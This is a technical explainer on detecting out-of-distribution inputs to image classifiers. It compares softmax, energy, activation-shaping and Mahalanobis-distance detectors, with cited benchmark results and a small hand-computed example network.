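# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs from a classifier's internal activations, and how path-based monitors compare

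## What out-of-distribution detectors do and how they are scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when an input to a trained machine-learning model comes from a different distribution than the training data. Such an input is called out-of-distribution (OOD), and an input from the same distribution is called in-distribution (ID). The usual setting is image classification, where a neural network learns from labelled photographs to sort images into a fixed list of classes. An OOD input is then most often an image of a class the network never learned. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a driving system that should warn its driver and hand over control when it encounters an object absent from its training data.

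Detectors differ mainly in which part of the network they use. Some use only the final outputs, while others use activations, the numbers that individual neurons produce for a given image. A smaller group, the path-based monitors, compares the neurons or connections that an input uses across several layers with those that training inputs used. The theory is that an unusual image may get a familiar label even though it takes a different path through the network. Tracking paths takes more bookkeeping than reading outputs, so it matters whether these monitors catch anything that simpler detectors miss.

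### Why a classifier always answers

A neural network is a stack of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant), and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the neuron's activation. The most common such function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Image networks often arrange neurons in channels, each a grid of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions in the image.

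The activations that enter the final classification layer form a vector, the penultimate features, written h. For each class k the final layer holds a weight vector w_k. Multiplying w_k and h entry by entry and adding up the results (plus, in most networks, a constant) gives the class's logit z_k, its raw score. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

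The sum in the denominator covers only the classes the network was trained on, and the probabilities always add up to one, so the formula leaves no share for "none of these". A network trained only on cats and dogs must divide all the probability between cat and dog when given an image of an airplane. It may even give one of them a very high probability, because an airplane can happen to have whatever feature the network uses to tell cats from dogs, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Training does not discourage this, because every training image belonged to one of the classes.

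Adding an extra class for everything else helps only as far as the designer can guess which inputs will turn up, and in most applications the designer cannot. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, two classes from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They filled a third "unknown" class with cups and skyscrapers. The unknown class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

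### A score and a threshold

Most detectors are instead post-hoc, meaning that an engineer adds them after the network has been trained. This avoids the expense of retraining a large network, and a detector that only monitors the network doesn't change its accuracy on ordinary images.

Almost all detectors follow the same steps. As an image passes through the network, the detector reads off certain numbers, and a formula combines them into a single score. The system accepts the network's answer if the score falls on one side of a threshold and raises an alarm if it falls on the other. Methods differ in the formula they use. The operator chooses the threshold based on how many false alarms are tolerable, and can set it using only ID images, for instance at the value that lets 95% of them through.

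*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) groups 21 post-hoc detectors by the information they use. Seven mainly use the network's outputs, four the penultimate features, and seven both. Two use layers from shallow to deep, and one uses gradients, which measure how the network's output would respond to small changes. None traces the connections that carried an image from layer to layer.

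Papers differ on whether a high score means an input is in-distribution or out-of-distribution. Krumpl and colleagues accept an input when its score is high, while the general rule in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) is to flag such an input. Flipping the sign converts one convention to the other, but a reader comparing two papers has to check which convention each uses.

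### What counts as out of distribution

"Different from the training data" covers several situations, and researchers often test a detector built for one of them on another.

The central case is semantic shift, in which inputs belong to classes the network never learned. The other broad kind is covariate shift, in which the classes stay the same but their appearance changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. A detector for semantic shift should flag a bicycle if the network never learned bicycles. A detector for covariate shift should flag night images, even if every object in them is familiar, because the network's accuracy is likely to drop. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts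 as separate axes and criticizes OOD benchmarks for not specifying which one they are meant to capture.

Most researchers want the detector to flag inputs from new classes. *COOkeD* (2025), for example, counts a known class in odd lighting or an odd style as in-distribution (ID) because the classifier should handle it. Yang and colleagues describe this as the mainstream view, but their definition also covers exceptions. They say a detector should flag inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". A general-purpose photo classifier should handle photos taken at dusk, but a medical classifier may have to reject any scan that departs from its training conditions, even if it shows a familiar disease.

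The same image can therefore trigger a correct alarm in one evaluation and a false alarm in another. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, addresses this with two settings. The standard setting tests detection alone. The "full-spectrum" setting also requires the detector not to flag known classes whose appearance has changed, and every detector in the benchmark performed considerably worse on it.

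OOD inputs are also classed as near-OOD if they closely resemble the training classes and far-OOD if they plainly do not. The original *OpenOOD* (2022) benchmark builds near-OOD sets that differ from the training data only in their classes, while its far-OOD sets also differ obviously in style. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which are also sets of small photographs. A good far-OOD result is ambiguous because the detector may have responded to the new classes or only to the new style.

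An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it. Yang and colleagues class these as covariate shift, since an altered image of a cat still shows a cat. They differ from a photograph of a cat at dusk because an attacker has searched for the change that does the most damage to this network. A detector may catch them by reacting to traces of that search, which an ordinary photograph of an unknown animal would not contain. Some recent work tests detectors on all these kinds of shift. *TASTE* (2026), for example, uses new datasets, ordinary image corruptions and several standard attacks, and keeps the kinds of shift separate.

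Adding a little noise to a photograph of a cat changes its appearance but not its class. An image made entirely of random pixels has no class, and researchers use such images as OOD inputs, although working cameras rarely produce them.

Plain misclassification is also a separate problem. If the network labels an ordinary photograph of a cat "dog", the image is ID but the answer is wrong, so a perfect error detector would flag it and a perfect OOD detector would not. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make the same distinction between misclassification detection, which concerns mistakes within the training distribution, and OOD detection, which concerns inputs from outside it. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, had already treated the two as distinct problems, and left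 adversarial examples to another paper.

### AUROC and FPR95

Reported results mostly use two metrics. Suppose a detector gives each of ten images, five ID and five OOD, a suspicion score between 0 and 1.

| Images | Suspicion scores |
|---|---|
| ID | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.70 |
| OOD | 0.35, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 |

AUROC is the chance that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random ID input. Here there are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs to compare. The OOD image at 0.35 beats three of the ID images, the one at 0.60 beats four, and the remaining three beat all five. That makes 3 + 4 + 15 = 22 wins out of 25, an AUROC of 88%. A detector that guesses gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a graph of the two error trade-offs over all thresholds. The area equals the share of pairs won, with ties counting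 half.)

FPR95, short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts at a single threshold, set so that it accepts 95% of ID inputs. With five ID images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold must sit just above 0.70. The OOD images at 0.35 and 0.60 fall below it, so FPR95 is 2 out of 5, or 40%. Lower is better. The name confuses newcomers because "positive" here means ID, so a false positive is an OOD image that the detector accepted rather than a false alarm.

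A single unusual ID image can change FPR95 much more than AUROC. Suppose the most suspicious ID image had scored 0.99 instead of 0.70. AUROC would fall from 88% to 76%, because that image would now score higher than every OOD image. FPR95 would jump from 40% to 100%, because the threshold would have to rise above 0.99 to accept that image, and every OOD image would then be accepted too. Real test sets contain thousands of images, and the 5% allowance means that a few unusual ID images have little effect. But FPR95 still depends heavily on the most suspicious ID images, while AUROC averages over all of them.

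Neither AUROC nor FPR95 accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other. Suppose one in a thousand of a camera's images is OOD, and a detector with an FPR95 of 40% uses the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images. Out of 100,000 images, it catches 60 of the 100 OOD ones but also flags about 5,000 ordinary ones, so only about 1% of the flagged images are OOD. OOD inputs are seldom this rare in benchmarks, since nobody knows the true proportion in advance.

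### Maximum softmax probability, the first detector

Hendrycks and Gimpel's simple detector takes the largest softmax probability, which belongs to the predicted class, and treats a low value as a sign that the input may be out-of-distribution. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the same paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". The method is now a historical baseline, but researchers still compare new detectors with it.

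The detector can work even when the network's probabilities are badly inflated, because detection depends only on their ordering. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and fed it images of random noise. The network assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%, which is absurdly high for noise. The detector still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits tended to get even higher probabilities. On notMNIST, a set of typeface characters, the average probability was 92% and the AUROC was 85%.

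The same score also detected ordinary mistakes. On CIFAR-10 it separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 93%, close to the 95% it reached in separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes. This sensitivity to mistakes makes it harder to tell OOD images from ID images that the network misclassifies. Krumpl and colleagues tested 56 versions of one network architecture and found that maximum softmax probability separated OOD images from correctly classified ID images with an average AUROC of 90.72%, but from misclassified ones with only 67.70%. Much of the score reflects how difficult an image is, whether it is ID or OOD. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics of the activations at many layers, scored 89.67% and 89.66% on the two groups and was no better than chance at finding errors, which is an advantage when the only goal is to detect OOD images.

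Li and colleagues extend this objection. A low softmax maximum shows that the network has spread its probability over several known labels, which can happen with ordinary images as well as those from unknown classes. Many photographs in ImageNet, the standard large collection with 1,000 classes, show objects from several classes at once. Output-based detectors reached an AUROC of only about 0.6 when separating these photographs from images of unknown classes. Networks can also be too confident on images from outside the known classes. On pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of the 1,000 classes, they were as confident as on ordinary images, and detection fell to roughly chance.

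*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced an early improvement called ODIN. ODIN divides the logits by a large constant, the temperature, before the softmax. It also shifts every pixel very slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, which tends to raise it more for ID images than for OOD ones. In one test, Liang et al. cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% with ODIN, but they had tuned the temperature and the size of the shift on 1,000 held-out images from the same OOD dataset.

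### A network small enough to compute by hand

The small, untrained network below illustrates what each kind of detector can and cannot detect, using few enough activations to follow on paper. Because the network is made up, its behaviour is not evidence of how often real detectors fail. It has three penultimate features, h = (h1, h2, h3), and two classes, A and B. The weights are (2, 0, 2) for A and (0, 2, 0) for B, with no added constants, so the logit for A is 2·h1 + 2·h3 and the logit for B is 2·h2.

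Training images of class A have average features (h1, h2, h3) of (1.8, 0.1, 0.2), and those of class B have (0.1, 1.8, 0.2). A images therefore normally switch on h1, B images normally switch on h2, and h3 stays close to zero for both. Within each class, the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 0.25 (a standard deviation of 0.5). The classifier then receives four inputs.

| Input | Features h | Logit A | Logit B | Maximum softmax probability |
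|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, an ordinary A image | (2, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0.982 |
| Q, active only in h3 | (0, 0, 2) | 4 | 0 | 0.982 |
| R, far too strong in h1 | (6, 0, 0) | 12 | 0 | above 0.999 |
| S, weak everywhere | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.599 |

The last column is calculated with the softmax formula. For P, the value is exp(4) / (exp(4) + exp(0)) = 54.6 / 55.6 = 0.982. The network assigns all four inputs to class A.

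With a threshold of 0.9, maximum softmax probability flags only S. If P is in-distribution and Q, R and S are out-of-distribution, the AUROC is 50%, because S has a lower maximum softmax probability than P, Q has the same one, and R has a higher one.

Q goes undetected because the final layer gives h1 and h3 the same weight for class A. Subtracting 2 from h1 and adding 2 to h3 changes neither logit, so no formula applied to the logits can distinguish P from Q. *CORE* (2026) identifies this as a limitation of all detectors that use only logits, because the final layer passes on only the part of the features that its weights pick up, and anything unusual in the rest is lost. To catch Q, a detector has to use h itself or the connections that produced the 4.

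The detector does worse on R, which it scores as safer than the ordinary image, P. R's features are P's multiplied by three, which triples the logits and pushes the largest softmax probability closer to one. The further an input moves from the training data in this direction, the safer it appears. Something similar happens in real networks. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that ReLU networks are almost always highly confident on inputs far enough from the training data.

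S is the success, but a qualified one, because the softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 0.4 for S. An image with features (1.8, 1.6, 0), such as a photograph with an A and a B side by side, has logits of 3.6 and 3.2. The difference is again 0.4, so the maximum softmax probability is also 0.599. The softmax discards the overall size of the logits, so it can't distinguish S, which has hardly any evidence for either class, from the photograph, which has plenty for both.

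## The energy score and the editing of activations before it

Unlike the softmax, the energy score reflects the overall size of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues proposed it in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) as a direct replacement for the maximum softmax probability. It uses the same logits and needs no training data. Most methods that edit a network's activations or weights compute it as their last step.

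### From logits to energy

For logits z_1 to z_K, the formula is

energy score = T · log Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

where T is a temperature, as in ODIN. Liu and colleagues recommend T = 1, because larger values made ID and OOD inputs harder to tell apart. A high score counts as in-distribution. (Strictly, "energy" is the negative of this number, so a paper that reports low energy for familiar images means the same thing.)

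The formula is a smoothed maximum. When one logit is far above the rest, the score is almost equal to that logit. When two are tied at the top, the score is about 0.69 higher than either. S, with logits of 1.2 and 0.8, scores 1.713, and the photograph with an A and a B side by side, with logits of 3.6 and 3.2, scores 4.113. The energy score therefore separates these two inputs, which the softmax could not do.

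With T = 1, the two scores are related by a short identity. Taking the logarithm of the largest softmax probability gives

log p_max = z_max − energy score

For P this is 4 − 4.018 = −0.018, and exp(−0.018) is the 0.982 from the earlier table. Liu and colleagues argue that the subtraction weakens the softmax. The largest logit and the energy score both tend to be higher for ID images, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the difference a detector needs. In their example, the network's softmax confidence was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for a house number from SVHN, a set of street-view digits. The energy scores for the same two images were 11.19 and 7.11.

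The energy scores for the four inputs to the small network are 4.018 (P), 4.018 (Q), 12.000 (R) and 1.713 (S). A threshold of 3 flags S and accepts the others, and the AUROC is 50%, the same as for the softmax. Q still ties with P, as it would under any score computed from the logits. R looks safer than it did under the softmax, where its score was only slightly higher than P's because the softmax can't exceed 1. The energy score has no upper limit and grows with the activation.

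### The claim that energy tracks density

Liu and colleagues also claim on theoretical grounds that the energy score is aligned with the probability density of the inputs. Density is higher where the training distribution produces more images, so a score that followed it would be a natural OOD detector.

The argument uses the Gibbs distribution, a standard recipe for turning any score into a density. One exponentiates the score and divides by a constant Z, chosen so that the result integrates to one over all possible inputs. With T = 1,

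log p(x) = energy score(x) − log Z

Since Z is the same for every input, ranking images by energy score ranks them by p. But p is a density built from the network's own scores, so the ranking reflects the density the training images came from only if p resembles that density.

Liu and colleagues argue from the training loss that training raises the energy score of ID images overall. For an image of class y, the loss is −z_y + log Σ_k exp(z_k). Training raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others in proportion to their current probabilities. The correct class usually dominates the sum, so the increase in its logit outweighs the decreases in the others.

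This falls well short of fitting a density. The loss depends only on differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit of an image changes neither its loss nor its probabilities, but raises its energy score by 5. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) identifies a direction in the space of penultimate features that raises all the logits equally. The loss does not determine where an image lies along that direction. The loss is also computed only on training images, so it does not keep the score low for other inputs. In the small network, the score rises without limit as h1 grows. If h1 could take any value, Z would be infinite and the density would not exist.

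An explicit density model would not necessarily detect OOD inputs well either. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that generative models, which learn a density directly, can assign high likelihood to OOD images. In their comparison, with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, the energy score reached an AUROC of 0.91, while the likelihoods from two generative models reached 0.64 and 0.67. Density is unlikely to explain the energy score's success, since models built to estimate density did so much worse.

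### The first results

The main experiment used a WideResNet, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on six OOD datasets. Replacing the softmax score with the energy score cut the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%, and it fell on two of the six datasets, from 88.50% to 85.22% on Textures and from 91.89% to 90.96% on SVHN. FPR95 improved on both, so much of the gain was at the one threshold it measures. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the average FPR95 fell from 80.41% to 73.60%, so the detector still missed nearly three-quarters of the OOD images.

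Liu and colleagues also retrained the network to separate ID images from a large collection of outliers by energy, which lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-10 to 3.32%. That version is no longer post-hoc, and it requires outlier images for training.

*Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports later ImageNet tests of both scores, using the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark and ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. On far-OOD images, which look nothing like the training data, the energy score had an AUROC of 89.47%, against 85.23% for the softmax. On near-OOD images, which resemble the training data, it had 75.89%, against 76.02%. The overall size of the logits helps to reject far-OOD images, but it did not help with near-OOD ones.

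### ReAct: clipping large activations

R gets a misleading energy score because one of its activations is far larger than in any ordinary image. Real OOD images often have such activations too. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) compared the penultimate features of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with those on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of species. The average activation was nearly the same for every unit on ImageNet but varied widely between units on iNaturalist, where a few were far above the rest.

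Sun and colleagues suggest that batch normalization is partly responsible. During training, this step subtracts each unit's average and divides by its standard deviation, and the network stores both numbers for later use. Because the stored numbers come from ImageNet photographs, they can be badly wrong for other images and leave some units' activations much too high. To test this, the researchers recalculated the numbers from a batch of OOD images. The activations became even again, and AUROC on iNaturalist rose from 89.95% to 99.59%. This can't serve as a detector, since it requires a batch of images already known to be OOD.

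They call this "one plausible explanation", but it can't be the full explanation, because they found similarly erratic activations in networks with two other kinds of normalization. One of these, group normalization, stores no training averages.

ReAct clips each activation h_i to min(h_i, c), recomputes the logits and takes their energy score. Sun and colleagues set c at the 90th percentile of activations on ID images, which was 1.00 in this network. This lowered the average FPR95 across four OOD datasets from 58.41% to 31.43%. Clipping at the 99th percentile instead gave 44.57%, and clipping at the 65th gave 74.62%, which was worse than not clipping because it also cut into the activations of ID images. Clipping at the 90th percentile also lowered classification accuracy from 75.08% to 73.75%, but a system can avoid this loss by using the original activations to classify the images it accepts.

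In the small network, clipping at 2.5 turns R into (2.5, 0, 0). Its logits become 5 and 0, and its energy score falls from 12.000 to 5.007. The other three inputs have no activation above 2.5 and keep their scores, so R still ranks above P. A lower limit would not put P above R, because clipping at 2 or below makes the two identical.

Clipping works better in real networks because each logit depends on many units. Suppose ten units each have a weight of 1 for some class. An ordinary image might activate each unit at 1, while an OOD image activates one at 10 and the rest not at all. Both images produce a logit of 10. After clipping at 1, the logit is still 10 for the ordinary image but falls to 1 for the OOD image.

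### DICE: keeping the weights that usually matter

Clipping can't catch Q, because its activation of 2 is an ordinary size, even though it occurs in a unit whose activation is normally low. *DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021) edits the final layer's weights instead of the activations. A connection's contribution is the amount it adds to the next neuron, which is its weight multiplied by the activation that enters it. DICE averages the contribution of every connection in the final layer over the training images, keeps the k connections with the largest averages, and sets the other weights to zero. It then computes the energy score from the resulting logits.

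Suppose the small network's training set has equal numbers of A and B images, so the average features are (0.95, 0.95, 0.2). The connections from h1 to A and from h2 to B each contribute 1.9 on average, the one from h3 to A contributes 0.4, and the other three contribute nothing. If DICE keeps two connections, it drops the one from h3 to A, which was the only source of Q's only nonzero logit. Both of Q's logits become zero, and its energy score is log 2, or 0.693, the lowest of the four. P stays at 4.018 and S drops slightly to 1.598. R stays at 12.000 because all of its excess passes through a connection that DICE keeps. The AUROC rises from 50% to 67%.

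DICE is similar to the path-based monitors, which follow contributions through several layers, but it uses only the last layer. It also removes connections permanently and doesn't check whether a particular image used an unusual set of connections.

Sun and Li motivated DICE with a network trained on CIFAR-10, in which a small group of units supplied most of the airplane logit for airplane photographs. OOD images also produced erratic contributions from many other units, which added up to a noisy and sometimes high logit. DICE removes that noise by dropping these connections. In a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, it cut FPR95 from 68.45% to 49.72%. Dropping just 10% of the weights gave much of the benefit, and dropping 99% began to hurt performance.

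On ImageNet, DICE reduced the average FPR95 from 58.41% to 34.75%, slightly worse than ReAct. ReAct did better on iNaturalist and two collections of scenes, but DICE did better on Textures, with an FPR95 of 31.72% compared with 47.30% for ReAct. Using both reduced the average to 27.25%. This is consistent with the small network, where ReAct's clipping acts on R and DICE acts on Q.

### ASH and SCALE: pruning and rescaling

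ReAct and DICE need statistics from ID images. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) introduced ASH, which uses only the activations of the image being tested. It sets the lowest activations to zero, often 60% to 90% of the total number, and handles the rest in one of three ways. ASH-P leaves them unchanged. ASH-B replaces them all with a single constant, chosen so that the activations have the same sum as before pruning. ASH-S multiplies them by exp(r), where r is the sum of the activations before pruning divided by the sum after pruning.

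On the same ImageNet test, FPR95 was 58.41% for plain energy, 50.32% for ASH-P, 22.73% for ASH-B and 22.80% for ASH-S. Pruning alone (ASH-P) therefore accounted for only a small part of the improvement. Djurisic and colleagues could not say why the method worked and invited others to explain it.

Xu and colleagues concluded that the improvement in detection comes from the rescaling. The ratio r measures how evenly an image spreads its activation across units. It is close to 1 when a few units hold nearly all of the activation, and larger when many units share it. Xu and colleagues modelled the activations as bell curves with the negative part set to zero. They showed that if the curve for ID images has a higher mean relative to its spread than the curve for OOD images, then r is larger for ID images over some range of pruning levels. Multiplying by exp(r) then raises the energy scores of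 ID images more than those of OOD images. Pruning lowers the scores of ID images more, because the small activations it removes make up a larger share of their total.

Their method, SCALE, therefore drops the pruning and multiplies every activation by exp(r). Compared with ASH-S, it raised AUROC from 79.63% to 81.36% on near-OOD images, but only from 96.47% to 96.53% on far-OOD images. Multiplying all the activations by the same number also preserves the order of the classes (exactly, if the final layer adds no constants), and accuracy stayed at 76.18%. The later variants LTS and AdaSCALE keep the same principle, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026).

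*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested the explanation's condition about means and spreads and found that it can fail. On three of four benchmarks, pruning separated ID from OOD images better than scaling did over a broad range of pruning levels. Xu and colleagues' finding that pruning hurts is therefore not a general rule, because which operation helps depends on the data and the percentile.

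The table gives the energy score of each input to the small network after each edit. For SCALE, only the largest activation counts as a survivor.

| Input | No edit | ReAct, clipped at 2.5 | DICE, two connections | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, an ordinary A image | 4.018 | 4.018 | 4.018 | 10.873 |
| Q, active only in h3 | 4.018 | 4.018 | 0.693 | 10.873 |
| R, far too strong in h1 | 12.000 | 5.007 | 12.000 | 32.619 |
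| S, weak everywhere | 1.713 | 1.713 | 1.598 | 8.918 |

SCALE gives S the biggest boost. S has little activation, but it is spread over three units, so its r is 2, while the other inputs have an r of 1. S's score was 43% of P's before scaling and is 82% afterwards. Three features are too few to fairly test a method designed for about two thousand, but the example shows that SCALE gives a larger boost to evenly spread activation, even when there is very little of it.

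Strong scaling also makes the energy score nearly equal to the largest logit, because the other classes then add little to it. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that the largest logit's share of the score grows with the scaling factor. In tests on ten networks, the largest logit dominated the score for both ID and OOD images. For S, its share rose from 70% to 99%.

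A more recent method chooses which activations to edit by their influence on the answer. In *Gradient Short-Circuit*, Gu, Qiao and Li (2025) compute how sensitive the predicted class's logit is to each feature, set the most sensitive 5% to zero and estimate the new energy score. They expect an OOD image's confidence to depend on a few such features and an ordinary image's to depend on many. They report an FPR95 of 23.15% on CIFAR-100, against 41.40% for ASH, and found that adding ASH to their method made it worse. The margin is uncertain because the new method may have been tested on a different trained network from the old ones. They describe running every method five times, but their FPR95 figures for energy, ReAct, DICE and ASH match those in the earlier papers to two decimals.

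### Why near-OOD and far-OOD images need different information

All of these edits affect the score only through the logits, so they can use only what the final layer passes on. ActSub, a method by Zöngür and colleagues, divides the penultimate features by how much they affect that layer's output. It applies singular value decomposition to the final layer's weights, which gives perpendicular directions in feature space, ordered by how strongly a step along each one moves the logits. The "decisive" part of an image's features lies along the strongest directions and the "insignificant" part along the weakest. ActSub places the boundary so that the two parts are about equally large on training images.

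ResNet-50 has 2,048 penultimate features and 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the insignificant part spans at least 1,048 dimensions that have no effect on any logit. The small network has one such dimension, and P and Q differ only along it. Both have the decisive part (1, 0, 1), but P's insignificant part is (1, 0, −1) and Q's is (−1, 0, 1).

ActSub applies SCALE and the energy score to the decisive part. For the insignificant part, it measures the angle between the image's features and those of the most similar images in a sample of the training set, an approach similar to the distance methods. It then raises one score to a power chosen on validation data and multiplies it by the other. Zöngür and colleagues tested the method's components on ImageNet with ResNet-50.

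| Score | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SCALE on all features | 81.36% | 96.53% |
| SCALE on the decisive part | 84.90% | 93.58% |
| Similarity of the insignificant part | 67.51% | 92.74% |
| ActSub, both parts combined | 84.24% | 96.96% |

The insignificant part is useful for detecting far-OOD images but poor for near-OOD ones. Zöngür and colleagues attribute its strength to training. Training pushes features towards directions that separate the known classes, for OOD images as well as ID ones, so the decisive parts of their features look alike. It barely changes the insignificant directions, which still record general properties of the image, much as an untrained network would. A picture of a striped texture differs from ordinary photographs in these properties, but a photograph of an unfamiliar animal probably doesn't, so a detector has to judge how consistent the evidence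 for the known classes is.

The insignificant part changes individual activations without changing the logits, so it interferes with SCALE's selection of the largest activations. Removing it raised AUROC by 3.5 points on near-OOD images but lowered it by 3 points on far-OOD images.

Zöngür and colleagues also tried defining the insignificant part as the directions in which training features vary least, which gave a far-OOD AUROC of 71.55%. Adding the single direction that raises all the logits equally increased this to 90.62%. Movement along that direction changes the energy score but not the softmax, which may help explain why energy beats the softmax on far-OOD images.

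The division is less clear on other networks. With MobileNetV2, a smaller convolutional network, the insignificant part scored 96.42% on Textures but only 70.43% on iNaturalist, although OpenOOD classes both as far-OOD. On this network, the insignificant part seems to be better at detecting unusual textures than inputs that are far from the training classes in general.

### When shaping fails

The main results for ReAct, DICE, ASH and SCALE come mostly from a few convolutional networks whose penultimate features are never negative. The gains can disappear entirely on other architectures. *ViM* (2022) tested ReAct on four more networks trained on ImageNet. ReAct's AUROC was 90.17% on Swin, a transformer, but 77.37% on DeiT, also a transformer, and 49.14%, no better than guessing, on RepVGG, a convolutional network.

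Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, are particularly difficult for these methods. *Classifier-head Informed Feature Masking and Prototype-based Logit Smoothing for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) found that ReAct and DICE did worse than the plain energy score on one of them, ViT-B/16. ASH does worst. *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) compared shaping methods on eight architectures and found that ASH-S's AUROC fell from 95.12% on ResNet-50 to 16.47% on ViT-B/16, and averaged 38.18% over all eight. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports a similar drop for ASH-P, from 83.00% to 21.17%.

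*CORE* traces the problem to ASH's assumption that most activations are close to zero, as they are after ReLU. Transformers end in layer normalization, which rescales each image's features and leaves them spread out, with many below zero. The lowest activations are then large negative numbers that may carry strong evidence, and ASH deletes them. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* demonstrates a related weakness in SCALE for features that have not passed through ReLU. Once some activations are negative, their total can be smaller than the sum of the largest ones, and r no longer measures how evenly the activation is spread.

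An AUROC of 16% is worse than having no detector, because OOD images usually score as safer than ID images. An operator who sets the threshold from ID images alone would not notice that the detector accepts nearly all the OOD images, because it would still accept 95% of ID images, as intended.

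## Distance from the training features: Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours

A distance-based detector records where the training images lie in the space of penultimate features and flags any input that lies far from them. Because it doesn't use the logits, it can catch Q, whose logits equal P's but whose features are unlike those of any training image.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) introduced the best-known detector based on distance from the training features. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the centre of a cluster relative to how much the cluster spreads in that direction.

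### Class means and one shared covariance matrix

An engineer passes the training images through the trained network and averages the penultimate features of each class to get its mean vector μ_c. They then subtract the class mean from each image's features and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from the differences across all classes. Σ describes how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together.

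All the classes share this matrix partly because a separate one for each class would need far more data. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and a ResNet-18 has 512 penultimate features. A covariance matrix computed from 500 images in 512 dimensions has no inverse, and the distance formula needs one:

D_c = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

D_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance from an image with features h to class c. The suspicion score is the smallest D_c over all classes. If the features are uncorrelated, D_c is the sum of the squared differences in each feature, each divided by that feature's variance.

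Correlations between features can change the Mahalanobis distance a great deal. Suppose two features each have a variance of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. A point 0.5 above the mean in both has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1.1. A point 0.5 above the mean in one and 0.5 below in the other has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 10, although both points are the same Euclidean distance from the mean.

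In the small network, the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 0.25. P differs from the mean of class A by 0.2, −0.1 and −0.2. The squares add up to 0.09, and dividing by 0.25 gives a squared Mahalanobis distance of 0.36.

| Input | Squared distance to A | Squared distance to B | Result at a threshold of 7.81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, an ordinary A image | 0.36 | 27.56 | accepted |
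| Q, active only in h3 | 25.96 | 25.96 | flagged |
| R, far too strong in h1 | 70.76 | 152.36 | flagged |
| S, weak everywhere | 7.16 | 8.52 | accepted |

If each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in several dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance from an image to its own class follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features. With three features, a threshold of 7.81 on the squared distance would accept 95% of the class's images. In practice, operators set the threshold from the distances of real ID images.

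Q and R, which the energy score accepted, are now far over the threshold. S is just under it, because its features, though small, are not very far from those of a weak A image. The AUROC is still 100%, since P is closer to its class than any of the three OOD inputs is to any class. The photograph with an A and a B side by side has features (1.8, 1.6, 0) and a squared distance of 9.16. It triggers an alarm even though it shows only known classes, because their combination is unusual.

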